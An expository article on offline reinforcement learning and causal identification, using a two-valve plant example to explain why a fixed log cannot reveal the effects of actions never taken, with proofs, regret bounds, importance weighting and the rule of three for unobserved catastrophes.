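# What logged data cannot tell us about actions never taken

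## Learning from a record of past actions

Offline reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting, often many thousands of times. An offline learner acts only after it has finished learning. It learns entirely from a log of situations, the actions someone took in them and what followed, and it cannot add to the log. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the log to the training set in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples.

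The difference between learning by trial and learning offline matters most when the learner is wrong. If a learner that works by trial overestimates the reward from an action, it will eventually take that action, receive less reward than it predicted, and lower its estimate. An offline learner keeps the error, which is first tested when people are already relying on the finished system.

People accept this limitation because trying actions out is often dangerous or expensive. No hospital would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals do have records of past treatments. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two more examples. A driving company cannot send out a possibly unsafe controller just to see what happens, so it works from logs of human driving. A recommendation service cannot keep showing people bad recommendations to find out how bad they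 are. Language models also start from a record. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of text that people have already written. The text so far corresponds to the situation, and the next word corresponds to the action. At this stage the model learns to imitate and is not yet trained to maximize a reward.

### A plant with two valves

In an invented example, the operators of a plant must open one of two valves, A or B, every morning. They have always opened A, which gives a daily reward of 1/2 in whatever unit the owners care about. Valve B would give 1 in one possible environment, the good one, and −L in another, the bad one, where L is positive. L might be the cost of a day's cleaning, or it might exceed everything valve A has ever yielded. The example adapts one from *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action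 Models* (Yu, 2026), in which the untried action gives either 1 or 0, but replaces the 0 with −L to allow for disasters.

An environment is the rule, which may involve chance, that determines what follows each action in each situation. The plant has one situation and two actions, so two numbers describe its environment completely. These are 1/2 and 1 in the good case, and 1/2 and minus L in the bad case. In medicine, the situation would be a patient's symptoms and test results, the action would be a treatment, and the environment would be the way bodies respond.

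A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the log, which here is "always open A". The target policy is one whose results we want to predict or that we are considering using. For example, an owner might propose opening valve B one day in ten, at random.

The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. For a single day at the plant, a policy that opens B with probability p has the value

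- 1/2 + p/2 in the good environment,
- 1/2 − p(1/2 + L) in the bad one.

The owner's one-in-ten proposal is therefore worth 0.55 in the good environment and, if L is 10, −0.55 in the bad one. When decisions follow one another, value is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, opening valve A every day forever is worth 1/2 + 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.99² × 1/2 + … = 50.

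The support of a log is the set of situation-action pairs to which the behaviour policy gives positive probability. An action is novel in a given situation if the pair lies outside the support, as with opening valve B. The same action can be novel in some situations and not in others. For example, penicillin is a routine treatment for most patients with certain infections, but it is close to novel for patients whose notes record an allergy to it.

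Situations can also be missing from the log, and a new policy tends to reach them. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has the correct action for every logged situation but still errs at a small rate ε when imitating those actions. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where another is more likely. If the learner can act and receive the correct actions for the situations it reaches, the bound improves to Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

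### Estimation and identification

We can be uncertain about what an action does because the log has too few records of it, or because it has none. Suppose valve A's reward varied, with an equal chance of being 0 or 1 each day, so that 1/2 was only its average. The average in the log would typically differ from the true average by about 0.05 after 100 days and by about 0.005 after 10,000. More data of the same kind reduces this estimation error, but it doesn't help with valve B, which has no entries in the log after either 100 or 10,000 days.

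Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction between identification and sampling problems to a 1949 thought experiment by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In it, the analyst fully knows the probability distribution that generates the data, which no finite sample can supply. Whatever the analyst still doesn't know is a problem of identification. Manski stresses that more data of the same kind cannot help with such a problem; only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its value. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), make the role of assumptions explicit. They define an effect as identifiable under a set of assumptions if, given those assumptions, the distribution of the data is compatible with only one value of the effect. If the data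 and assumptions narrow the possible values to a range but not to a single value, the effect is partially identified.

It is hard to tell which sort of gap a real log contains. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, construct a table in which all 15 people with a certain combination of traits took an action. Perhaps such people cannot go without it, in which case the gap is one of identification. Or perhaps one in a hundred does, and the sample happened to miss them. At that rate, a group of 15 has an 86% chance of including no such person, so the table is only weak evidence for either explanation. The same gap in a group of 1,000 would settle the matter fairly well, because that chance would be below 1 in 20,000. With 15, the analyst needs information about the people that is not in the table. This doubt does not arise in the plant example, which stipulates that the operators'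 policy gives valve B a probability of zero.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure that covers both rarely taken and never taken actions. It divides how often a policy would produce each situation-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio. If the operators had opened valve B one day in a hundred, a policy of always opening it would score 100. In simple one-step problems, a good learner's shortfall is roughly proportional to the square root of this ratio divided by the number of log entries. A score of 100 therefore requires a log about fifty times as long as a score of 2 does for the same shortfall. If the operators never opened valve B, the ratio is infinite because its denominator is zero, and no log of their actions would be long enough.

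According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early theory required data that covered every policy one might consider, while later work requires only that the data cover the target policy. This helps a good deal when the target policy is close to past practice. For example, an owner who wants to know the value of "always open A" has enough data to estimate it.

### Three conditions for reading an effect off a record

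A log can be very informative within its support, even when nobody ran an experiment. *Causal Inference* works through invented data on 20 heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died (54%), and of the 7 who did not, 3 died (43%), so the transplant looks harmful. But the doctors had given transplants more often to critically ill patients, and comparing patients in similar condition shows that the transplant made no difference. Among the 8 patients in better condition, the death rate was one in four with or without a transplant. Among the 12 critical patients, it was two in three either way.

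That conclusion depends on three conditions. In the notation below, s is the situation, a is an action and Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if someone took action a.

Consistency requires that when the log records action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). This fails whenever one name covers several actions. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of the same operation under the same written protocol. In one, experienced surgeons took the high-risk patients and almost nobody died. In the other, the hospital assigned surgeons without regard to risk and many patients died, so "the operation" covered more than one action. Likewise, if some operators open valve A fully and others halfway, "open A" may have no single payoff.

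Having no hidden common causes means that, among cases in the same recorded situation, nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability. It would fail for the heart patients if doctors preferred to operate on non-smokers and nobody had written down who smoked.

Positivity, or overlap, requires that every action under consideration has a probability above zero in every situation that matters. In reinforcement learning this is usually called coverage. In lecture slides from McGill University (2022), the requirement is that the behaviour policy give positive probability to any action the target policy might take. Only three of the critically ill heart patients went without a transplant, so positivity in that group depends on them. If the doctors had operated on them too, there would be no death rate without surgery to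 compare with the two in three who died after it.

Together the conditions turn a question about what would happen into a count of what did happen:

P(Y(a) = y | s) = P(Y(a) = y | s, a) = P(Y = y | s, a)

The left-hand side is the probability of outcome y if someone were to take action a in situation s. The first equality holds because, with no hidden common cause, the cases in which someone took a are a representative sample of all cases in situation s. The second equality follows from consistency. The last two expressions refer to the share of y among cases with action a, so they are defined only if such cases exist, which positivity guarantees. There are no such days for valve B, so the formula is undefined there. Proving that every other method fails too requires a separate argument about environments that produce the same log.

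The three conditions differ in how far anyone can check them. Experts have to judge whether an action is defined sharply enough. Nobody can test for hidden common causes from the log alone, because the test would need the outcomes of actions that people did not take. Positivity is the only condition that an analyst can sometimes check by counting. It is also independent of the other two. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) treats hidden causes and thin coverage as separate problems that need separate remedies. A log that contains every action can still mislead if there are hidden common causes. The plant has only the coverage problem. "Open B" is well defined, and no hidden cause influences the operators' choice because they open valve A whatever else is happening, but the log therefore has no record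 of what happens when they open B.

### Why an optimising learner leaves the record

A learner that only copied the operators would never have to consider valve B. But to improve on their behaviour, it must at some point act differently. As Levine and colleagues put it, the learner then has to answer "what if" questions about courses of action that the data do not show.

Maximising makes this worse, because a learner that picks the action with the highest score favours actions whose scores are too high by mistake. This happens even with actions that have been tried, if only rarely. If a clinic has given one drug to 499 patients, of whom 60% recovered, and another to a single patient who recovered, the second drug has the better average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log size of 500 or more, there is a two-action problem in which choosing the action with the best average gives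 an expected reward nearly 0.3 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An action that was never taken has no average reward in the log, but a neural network will still give it a score by generalising from other actions. Suppose there are ten such actions, each truly worth 0, and the network scores each one either 1 too high or 1 too low, independently and with equal probability. The probability that at least one of them scores 1 is 1023 in 1024. A system that picks the highest score will therefore almost always choose one of them over a known action that reliably yields 1/2.

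Over a sequence of decisions, the error also spreads backwards to earlier actions. Q-learning methods score today's action as today's reward plus the discounted score of the best action available tomorrow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that "best" here ranges over all actions, including those that never occur in the data. Suppose tomorrow's best logged action deserves a score of 5, but one that was never logged has a mistaken score of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 9.9 to the score of today's action instead of 4.95, and most of the excess carries over to the score of yesterday's action.

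Learning a model of the environment and planning with it does not solve this problem. The plan that looks best may exploit a flaw in the model. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes this hazard for plans that drift outside the data's support. Yu makes the related point that a model can be exactly right about every action in the log, but the optimised policy still depends on extrapolation if it takes other actions. At the plant, a learner that scores valve B above 1/2 will open it, and the log contains no evidence against that score.

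## Why two environments with the same log cannot be told apart

The formula for calculating an effect from a log is undefined for valve B, because it needs days on which someone opened that valve. No other method can work out valve B's reward from the record of valve A either. We can prove this for all methods at once by comparing two environments that produce the same log.

1. Two environments agree on every supported situation-action pair, so each such pair leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both.
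2. The log therefore has the same probability distribution in both environments, however long it is.
3. Any algorithm that works from the log therefore behaves the same way in both, even if it makes some choices at random.
4. The environments differ on a novel action, so no single answer about that action is right in both.

At the plant, opening valve A gives a reward of 1/2 in both the good and bad environments. After n days, the log in either environment is n copies of the line "opened A, received 1/2". A program that predicts the reward for valve B from this log will make the same prediction in both environments, but the true reward is 1 in the good one and −L in the bad one.

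The second step needs more care when chance plays a part. Suppose a log records situations s₁, s₂, …, actions a₁, a₂, … and rewards r₁, r₂, …. Write π for the behaviour policy and E for the environment. The probability of any particular log is a product:

P(log) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × E(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × E(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Only the E factors can differ between the two environments. If every pair in the log is in the support, those factors are the same in both environments, so the product is too. If some pair is outside the support, its π factor is zero, so the log has probability zero in both. Each possible log therefore has the same probability in both environments, however long it is. This holds even if the operators adapt to past results, as long as they would respond to the same history in the same way in both environments.

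### Tests, estimates and intervals

Suppose the owners want to know which environment they are in. A test is any procedure that takes the log as input and outputs "good" or "bad". Let x be the probability that it outputs "good", which is the same in both environments. The test is wrong with probability x in the bad environment and 1 − x in the good one. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a coin is wrong with probability 1/2 in each environment, so no test based on the log has a lower worst-case error probability than a coin toss.

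No procedure can use the log to estimate valve B's reward accurately in both environments, either. If L is 10, the true reward is 1 in one environment and −10 in the other, so any estimate's distances from these two values add up to at least 11. A procedure produces the same estimates with the same probabilities in both environments, so its average errors in the two also add up to at least 11, and one of them must be at least 5.5. Always estimating the midpoint, −4.5, achieves this bound, with an error of 5.5 in both environments. In general, the bound is half the gap between the two rewards, which is (1 + L)/2 here.

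Statisticians often report an interval instead of a single number, and a valid 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. An interval for valve B must therefore miss 1 at most 5% of the time in the good environment and miss −10 at most 5% of the time in the bad one. The procedure produces the same intervals with the same probabilities in both environments, so the interval must contain 1, −10 and everything between them at least 90% of the time. If a procedure's intervals are always narrower than 11, they can never contain both values, so in at least one environment they contain the true value at most half the time.

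None of these bounds shrinks as the log grows. If the operators never open valve B, the worst-case error stays at 50%. If they instead open it on one day in a thousand, chosen at random, a single such day reveals which environment it is, and until then the owners can do no better than toss a coin. The chance that n days pass without such a day is 0.999ⁿ, so the worst-case error is half of that, or 18% after 1,000 days and 0.3% after 5,000.

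Even a log that covers every action may have to be impractically long. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs two environments with hidden states and a behaviour policy that depends on past events. The policy tries every action, but a reset erases the evidence that matters for the target policy. The number of logged episodes needed to estimate the target policy's value to within 1/8 grows like (3/2)^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. That factor is about 3,300 for 20 steps and 640 million for 50. More data of the same kind would eventually make the estimate possible, which it would not do if an action were missing from the log.

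### What the log does determine

The same reasoning shows which policies we can evaluate from a log. If a target policy takes only supported actions in supported situations, each course of events under it has the same probability in all environments that match on the support, so the policy has the same value in all of them.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a standard way to estimate the target policy's value. The method multiplies the total reward of each logged sequence of events by an importance ratio, which is the probability of that sequence under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate, provided that the log covers the target policy.

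The owner proposes to open valve B one day in ten. If the operators had opened B one day in a hundred, each valve-A day would get a weight of 0.9/0.99 and each valve-B day a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10. In the good environment, the weighted average would correctly be 0.55. In the actual log, every day is a valve-A day with a weight of 0.9, so the calculation gives 0.45. The true value is 0.55 in the good environment and, with L = 10, −0.55 in the other. The calculation produces no warning, and its answer would be correct only if valve B yielded exactly 0.

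Logs from websites that always rank their results in the same way have a similar gap. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats such data as an extreme case of missing support, in which existing reweighting methods largely fail. Its proposed method relies instead on the randomness in what users click.

### Regret and the value of one trial

Yu gives the two-environment construction in a very bare form. The behaviour policy always takes action 0, which yields 0 in both environments. Action 1 yields 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Either way, the log contains nothing but action 0 and outcome 0. (A companion construction produces the same ambiguity through a hidden common cause, even though the log covers both actions.)

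Yu changes the rewards to measure how much a learner loses by not knowing which environment it is in. The logged action now yields 1/2, and the untried action yields 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one, which is the plant with L = 0. The learner must choose a single probability p of taking the untried action in both environments. Its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the good environment, where the best choice is p = 1, and p/2 in the bad one, where the best choice is p = 0.

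| Policy | Regret if B pays 1 | Regret if B pays 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Toss a coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always open B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two regrets always add up to 1/2, so every learner has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. More data would not lower this bound, because Yu already gives the learner the log's entire probability distribution. The learner also knows what each outcome is worth.

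A learner that exactly imitates the log never opens B and has a worst-case regret of 1/2. The same is true of systems that first predict a future, such as the next few frames of a video, and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that under ideal training on the same log, these systems learn the same policy as direct imitation.

One trial of the untried action yields 1 or 0, which reveals the environment and lets the learner act with zero regret from then on. If the payoffs were noisy, telling the environments apart would take more trials. The calculation also leaves out the loss from the trial itself. At the plant with L = 10, opening valve B once in the bad environment yields 10.5 less than opening valve A. If L stands for the destruction of the plant, the owners learn which environment they were in too late to use the information.

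A learner still needs such trials even when it has a long log of other actions. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) describes a learner that starts with a log and then acts for K rounds, with three actions available. The log contains only the third action, so the learner still has to try the others, and its regret is of order √K however large the log is. A log can reduce the number of trials needed for the actions it covers, though. In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also uses two environments with identical logs, a learner that starts with no log needs on the order of 1/Δ² episodes to detect a difference in reward of size Δ.

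In Yu's example all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and nobody can lose more than 1/2. Losses at the plant have no such limit. A policy that opens valve B with probability p has a regret of p(1/2 + L) in the bad environment. If p is 1% and L is a million, that is about 10,000 a day. For any p above zero, the regret grows without limit as L increases, and the log is the same for every value of L.

An owner who never opens valve B has a regret of at most 1/2, but only because valve B is at best slightly better than valve A. Suppose instead that valve B yields either 10 or −10. The owner might then forgo 9.5 a day by leaving it closed, and no policy has a worst-case regret below about 5. If both the possible gain and the possible loss grow without limit, so does the worst-case regret of every policy.

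### The same proof in a game

*Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) gives a version of the proof for games with several players. Three players each choose action 0 or action 1. In the log, player 1 always chose 0, player 2 chose 1 a quarter of the time, and player 3 chose 1 half the time. The analyst wants to know what player 1 would earn by switching to action 1.

Two games fit the log. In the first, player 1 earns 0.4 on average, plus 0.1 for choosing action 1. The second adds a further bonus of 0.2 when players 1 and 2 both choose action 1. Both games have the same random noise in the payoffs, of up to 0.1. Since player 1 never chose action 1, neither bonus appeared, and player 1's logged payoffs average 0.4 in either game. After switching to action 1, player 1 would earn an average of 0.50 in the first game and 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55 in the second. By the argument about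 x and 1 − x, any test to determine which game produced the log has a worst-case error of at least 1/2.

The problem can arise even when no outcome is disastrous and the log is varied. In this example, the two payoffs differ by only 0.05, and players 2 and 3 varied their actions widely. That variation doesn't help tell the environments apart, because the bonus in question depends on an action that player 1 never took.

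Wang and colleagues also calculate the error of a payoff model that omits such a bonus. If player 1 chose action 1 with probability p in the log, the model's squared error once player 1 always chooses action 1 is 1/p times its squared error on the log. At p = 1%, it is 100 times as large. At p = 0, the omission causes no error on the log, so a model can predict held-out log entries perfectly and still be wrong by any amount about the payoff from action 1.

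### Sequences of actions

When decisions follow one another, a log can lack evidence about everything that happens after a single novel action. Suppose opening valve B once changes the plant permanently, so that it yields either 1 a day or −L a day from then on, whatever the operators do. With a discount factor of 0.99, opening valve A every day is worth 50, while opening valve B is worth either 100 or −100L. If L is 10, the value of opening valve B differs by 1,100 between the two environments, a hundred times the difference for a single day.

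The same proof applies because the environments still agree on every supported pair. They can also disagree about familiar actions. No log entry comes from the changed plant, so opening valve A is a novel action there and might be harmless or ruinous.

Under discounting, a novel action matters less the later it comes. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, calculate how far their offline learning method can fall short of the best policy. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the remaining shortfall is at most

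2R/(1 − γ) × the average of γ^T,

where rewards lie between −R and R, γ is the discount factor, and T is the number of steps before the best policy first uses a situation-action pair that the learner cannot model reliably. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 200 when the best policy needs such a pair immediately, 73 when it needs one after 100 steps, and zero when it never does. Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every offline method, which matches their own up to logarithmic factors.

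Discounting does not help in this way if the owners care about the long-run average reward. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) proves that the log must then cover the situations the target policy passes through as well as those in which it eventually settles. Covering only the latter is not enough, however much data there is. For example, a log might show that a plant earns 1 a day once it is hot, but contain no record of anyone heating it. Two environments that differ only in which valve heats the plant would produce that same log. The paper also shows that a limited number of records from the intermediate situations is enough, however close to the best policy the learner needs to get.

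A learner can know that a situation is valuable without knowing which action earns that value. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem in which the first choice leads to one of two branches, and the correct action in either branch earns 1. The log contains the correct action for one branch, but in the other branch the correct action is one of two that nobody ever took. Environments that differ only in which of those two actions earns the 1 therefore produce the same log.

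The sensible plan is to head for the branch with the logged action, and the log covers that plan well. But the learner must first work out which choice leads there. Liu and colleagues prove that this can take a very large log, even if the learner starts with a list of just four candidate value functions, one of which is correct. If the log had also contained the rewarded action in the other branch, a learner that made the wrong first choice would have lost only the small difference in immediate reward between the two options.

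The two-environment proof no longer applies if whoever designs the data collection gives every action a positive probability, but this may not help much in practice when sequences are long. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, with k actions, S situations and episodes of H steps, even the best behaviour policy fixed in advance needs on the order of k^min(S − 1, H)/ε² episodes for the learner to get within ε of the best result. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 21 situations, k^min(S − 1, H) is about a million. The reason is much the same as with a combination lock, where random turns of the dial try every digit but rarely produce the whole combination, and until they do, the log has no record of what is behind the door. When the goal is the long-run average reward, Xiao and colleagues show that the number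 of episodes needed is infinite.

A learner that imitates an expert can also reach situations that are not in the log, because some imitation methods try to earn as much reward as the expert without copying the expert's exact choices. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that an important class of these methods can fall short of the expert even with unlimited demonstrations.

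### Conditions for the argument

The proof needs both environments to be possible. If the owners found that valves A and B feed the same pipe and have exactly the same effect, they could rule out both the good environment and the bad one. Assumptions of this kind can remove much uncertainty, but they must rule out at least one member of every such pair before the log can settle the question. So whether a program's confident prediction about a novel action is justified depends on which environments its designers have excluded, and on what grounds.

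The environments must also agree exactly on the support. For example, a dangerous valve B might make the pipes vibrate slightly even on days when the operators open valve A. If the log records vibrations, it will differ between the two environments, and an analyst with enough days of data could tell them apart.

The operators' behaviour could also indicate which environment produced the log. Suppose they leave valve B closed because an engineer told them it was dangerous, and would have opened it otherwise. Then the good environment would have produced a different log. But the learner can use this only if it knows why the operators leave the valve closed, because operators who did so out of habit would produce the same log in both environments.

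The proof also does not apply to an algorithm with another source of information about the environment, such as an accurate manual for valve B. More computing power or a larger network is not such a source, because the output still depends only on the log and on random choices. For instance, a network might predict valve B's reward by analogy with valve A, but it would make the same prediction in both environments and so be wrong in at least one.

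An algorithm can avoid error by declining to answer. Wang and colleagues built this option into a method for choosing between models of a game. The method checks whether the log supports every comparison it has to make, and abstains if not. In their main simulations, it abstained in all 61,440 cases where support was missing and answered in 92% of the others.

The bound on regret requires the best action to differ between the two environments. If valve B yielded either 0.1 or 0.3, the owners still could not tell which from the log, and any estimate would be off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. But valve A would be the better choice in both, so the owners could choose it with no regret.

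### What does not follow

The proof treats the good and bad environments in exactly the same way, so it does not show that novel actions are bad. Every useful medicine was once a novel treatment, and an owner who never opens valve B makes a serious mistake if the environment is the good one.

The proof also doesn't show that novel actions are likely to be bad, because its bounds describe the worse of two environments without assigning a probability to either. Suppose an owner is 90% confident, before reading the log, that valve B is good. The log is equally probable in both environments, so by Bayes' rule the owner should still be 90% confident afterwards. The owner should then expect a test that always returns "good" to be wrong with only 10% probability, even though it is certain to be wrong in the bad environment. Whether 90% is reasonable depends on the owner's other evidence.

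Knowledge from outside the log can still narrow the possible rewards for opening valve B. If an engineer can guarantee that the reward is never below −2, the range shrinks from [−10, 1] to [−2, 1], and the worst-case error of the best estimate falls from 5.5 to 1.5. The owners cannot check this against the log, so the smaller error is only as reliable as the engineer's reasons for giving the guarantee.

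## Gaps in a log, and what a clean record says about catastrophe

The two-environment proof applies to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. Logs can have other gaps, and more data of the same kind closes only some of them.

| What the log lacks | Example at the plant | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| An action with zero probability | The operators never open valve B | No |
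| An action with a small probability | They open valve B one day in a thousand | Yes, but it may take a very long log |
| A new sequence of familiar actions | They have never gone two weeks without flushing the pipes | Only if they sometimes skip a flush |
| The reason for an action | They choose a valve by looking at a light that the log omits | No |
| A rare outcome of a familiar action | Valve A could burst the pipes but never has | Yes, each clean day lowers the highest plausible rate |

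A short log may not show whether an action is rare or impossible. If the operators open valve B on average one day in a thousand, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 daily records will include no opening.

### Rare actions in long sequences

Even when a rare action does appear in the log, estimates that depend on it can be very unstable. In the earlier example, where the operators open valve B one day in a hundred and the owner proposes one day in ten, the importance ratio is 10 on valve-B days and 0.9/0.99 on the others. These ratios average 1, as importance ratios always do when the log covers the target policy. How widely they vary depends on their second moment, which is the average of their squares:

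0.01 × 10² + 0.99 × (0.9/0.99)² ≈ 1.82

If the outcome depends on a sequence of days, the ratio for the sequence is the product of the daily ratios. When the daily choices are independent, the second moment of that product is the daily second moment raised to the power of the number of days, which is about 395 for ten days and about 60 million for thirty. An analyst would need roughly 80 one-day records, 39,000 ten-day records or 6 billion thirty-day records to bring the average ratio in the log within about 0.1 of its true value of 1.

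In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey this problem in fields from chemistry to climate science. They distinguish thin overlap, where the ratio exists but varies enormously, from missing support, where it doesn't exist. Analysts often cap very large ratios, which makes an estimate steadier but adds some bias. This is reasonable when overlap is thin. When the action is missing altogether, a cap can still make the numbers look stable, but the value remains unidentifiable.

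The compounding can sometimes be avoided. At the plant as first described, one day has no effect on the next, so the owner can weight each day separately. Other methods replace the long product with a single ratio by comparing how often each situation-action pair occurs in the long run under the two policies. Chen and colleagues point out that this works for long-run averages but not for questions such as whether the pipes will burst within a month.

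Chen and colleagues show that if the target policy can take even one step that is impossible under the behaviour policy, some sequences are possible under the target policy and impossible under the behaviour policy. That is enough to rule out an importance ratio for the whole distribution (a failure of absolute continuity), but the two distributions over sequences can still overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they claim that the distributions are mutually singular, which would mean that some set of sequences has probability one under one policy and probability zero under the other.

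The plant is a counterexample. If the operators always open valve A, the probability of opening it ten days in a row is 1 under their policy and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, under the owner's. The log shows what happens in that 35% of cases but has no data on the other 65%. Over thirty days the overlap between the two policies falls to about 4%, and it reaches zero only for an infinite sequence of days.

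### New sequences of familiar actions

Suppose the operators flush the pipes every Sunday. The log has thousands of entries for opening valve A, but none from a day when the pipes had gone two weeks without a flush. If deposits build up, opening valve A on such a day might burst the pipes. Doctors have a similar problem with two drugs that many patients have taken separately but nobody has taken together.

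Whether opening valve A is novel here depends on how the analyst defines the situation. If the situation is just "morning at the plant", the action is familiar. If it includes the time since the last flush, the action is novel once that time exceeds a week, and records from another thousand Sundays with a flush would contain no example of it.

More data does help if the operators sometimes forget. If they miss one flush in twenty at random, the log will soon include some two-week gaps. But they will miss four flushes in a row only about once in 160,000 weeks, or every 3,000 years. An analyst could learn more quickly from a gauge that measures the deposits. If hard water sometimes produces deposits within a week that are as thick as those from missed flushes, those days are also evidence about missed flushes, provided that only the thickness matters.

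### When the log omits the reason for an action

Yu's second construction shows that a log can cover every action and still not be enough to determine what the actions do. In a version with valves, a light on the control panel comes on at random on half of all days. The operators open valve B when the light is on and valve A when it is off, but nobody records the light. The log shows a reward of 1 whenever they open valve B and 0 whenever they open valve A.

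Two environments fit this log. In one, the valve determines the reward, so B always gives 1 and A always gives 0. In the other, the light determines the reward, perhaps because it indicates high pressure in the supply, and the valve makes no difference. Both environments produce "opened B, received 1" half the time and "opened A, received 0" the other half, so more data of the same kind will not show which is true. But if the owner orders the operators to open valve B every day, the average reward will be 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second.

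Starting to record the light would not be enough, because the operators never open valve B when the light is off, so doing that would then count as a novel action. A better remedy is to choose the valve by coin toss for a few weeks. The light would then not influence the choice, and the average reward on valve-B days would approach either 1 or 1/2, even if nobody recorded the light.

In Yu's pair of environments, the owner could open valve B every day without regret, because valve B is at least as good as valve A in both. But the log also fits an environment in which opening valve B while the light is off gives −10. Opening it every day would then give an average of −4.5, even though the average on valve-B days in the log is 1.

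Imitating the operators can also fail. Yu points out that a learner that can't see the hidden information can match how often people take each action, but not when they take it. Suppose the reward is 1 if the valve matches the light and 0 otherwise. The operators get 1 every day. An imitator that opens each valve half the time, without seeing the light, averages 1/2.

### Ten thousand days without a disaster

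So far we have assumed that valve A is safe. Suppose instead that each opening has an unknown probability p of bursting the pipes, independent of earlier openings. If the pipes haven't burst in n openings, how large could p be?

The chance of n clean openings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

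For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 patients.

After 10,000 openings without a burst, or about 27 years, the upper limit on the burst rate is 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this calculation for AI models that answer large numbers of queries. At the limit, a million more openings would lead to about 300 bursts. We can imagine these openings spread over many identical plants,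 since a single plant might not survive its first burst. At the same rate, one plant would have a 95% chance of at least one burst in its next 10,000 openings.

The size of the loss from a burst therefore matters even for valve A, the familiar one. Each normal opening gives 1/2. If a burst loses more than about 1,700, the upper limit on the chance of a burst doesn't rule out that opening valve A is worse, on average, than leaving both valves shut.

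None of this evidence applies to valve B. It has had no clean openings, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p below 1, so the upper limit stays at 1 no matter how many days valve A is used. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, someone would have to open valve B 3,000 times without a burst.

The upper limit is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, but few doctors would have expected the new agent to be that dangerous. Starting from a prior distribution centred on the old rate, Winkler and colleagues get a limit of 0.11% and an average estimate of 0.022%. These figures depend heavily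 on the prior. Even among priors that statisticians commonly treat as neutral, the limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8%.

Using the rule-of-three limit as a cautious estimate can also make a serious risk look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the limit is used as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder is about 2%. With an estimate based on everything the family had learned about the test, it is about 5%. The deliberately high false-positive rate made the disorder seem less likely. Drug regulation has a related problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for some side effects first discovered after a drug is on the market, which can make those effects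 seem more common than they are.

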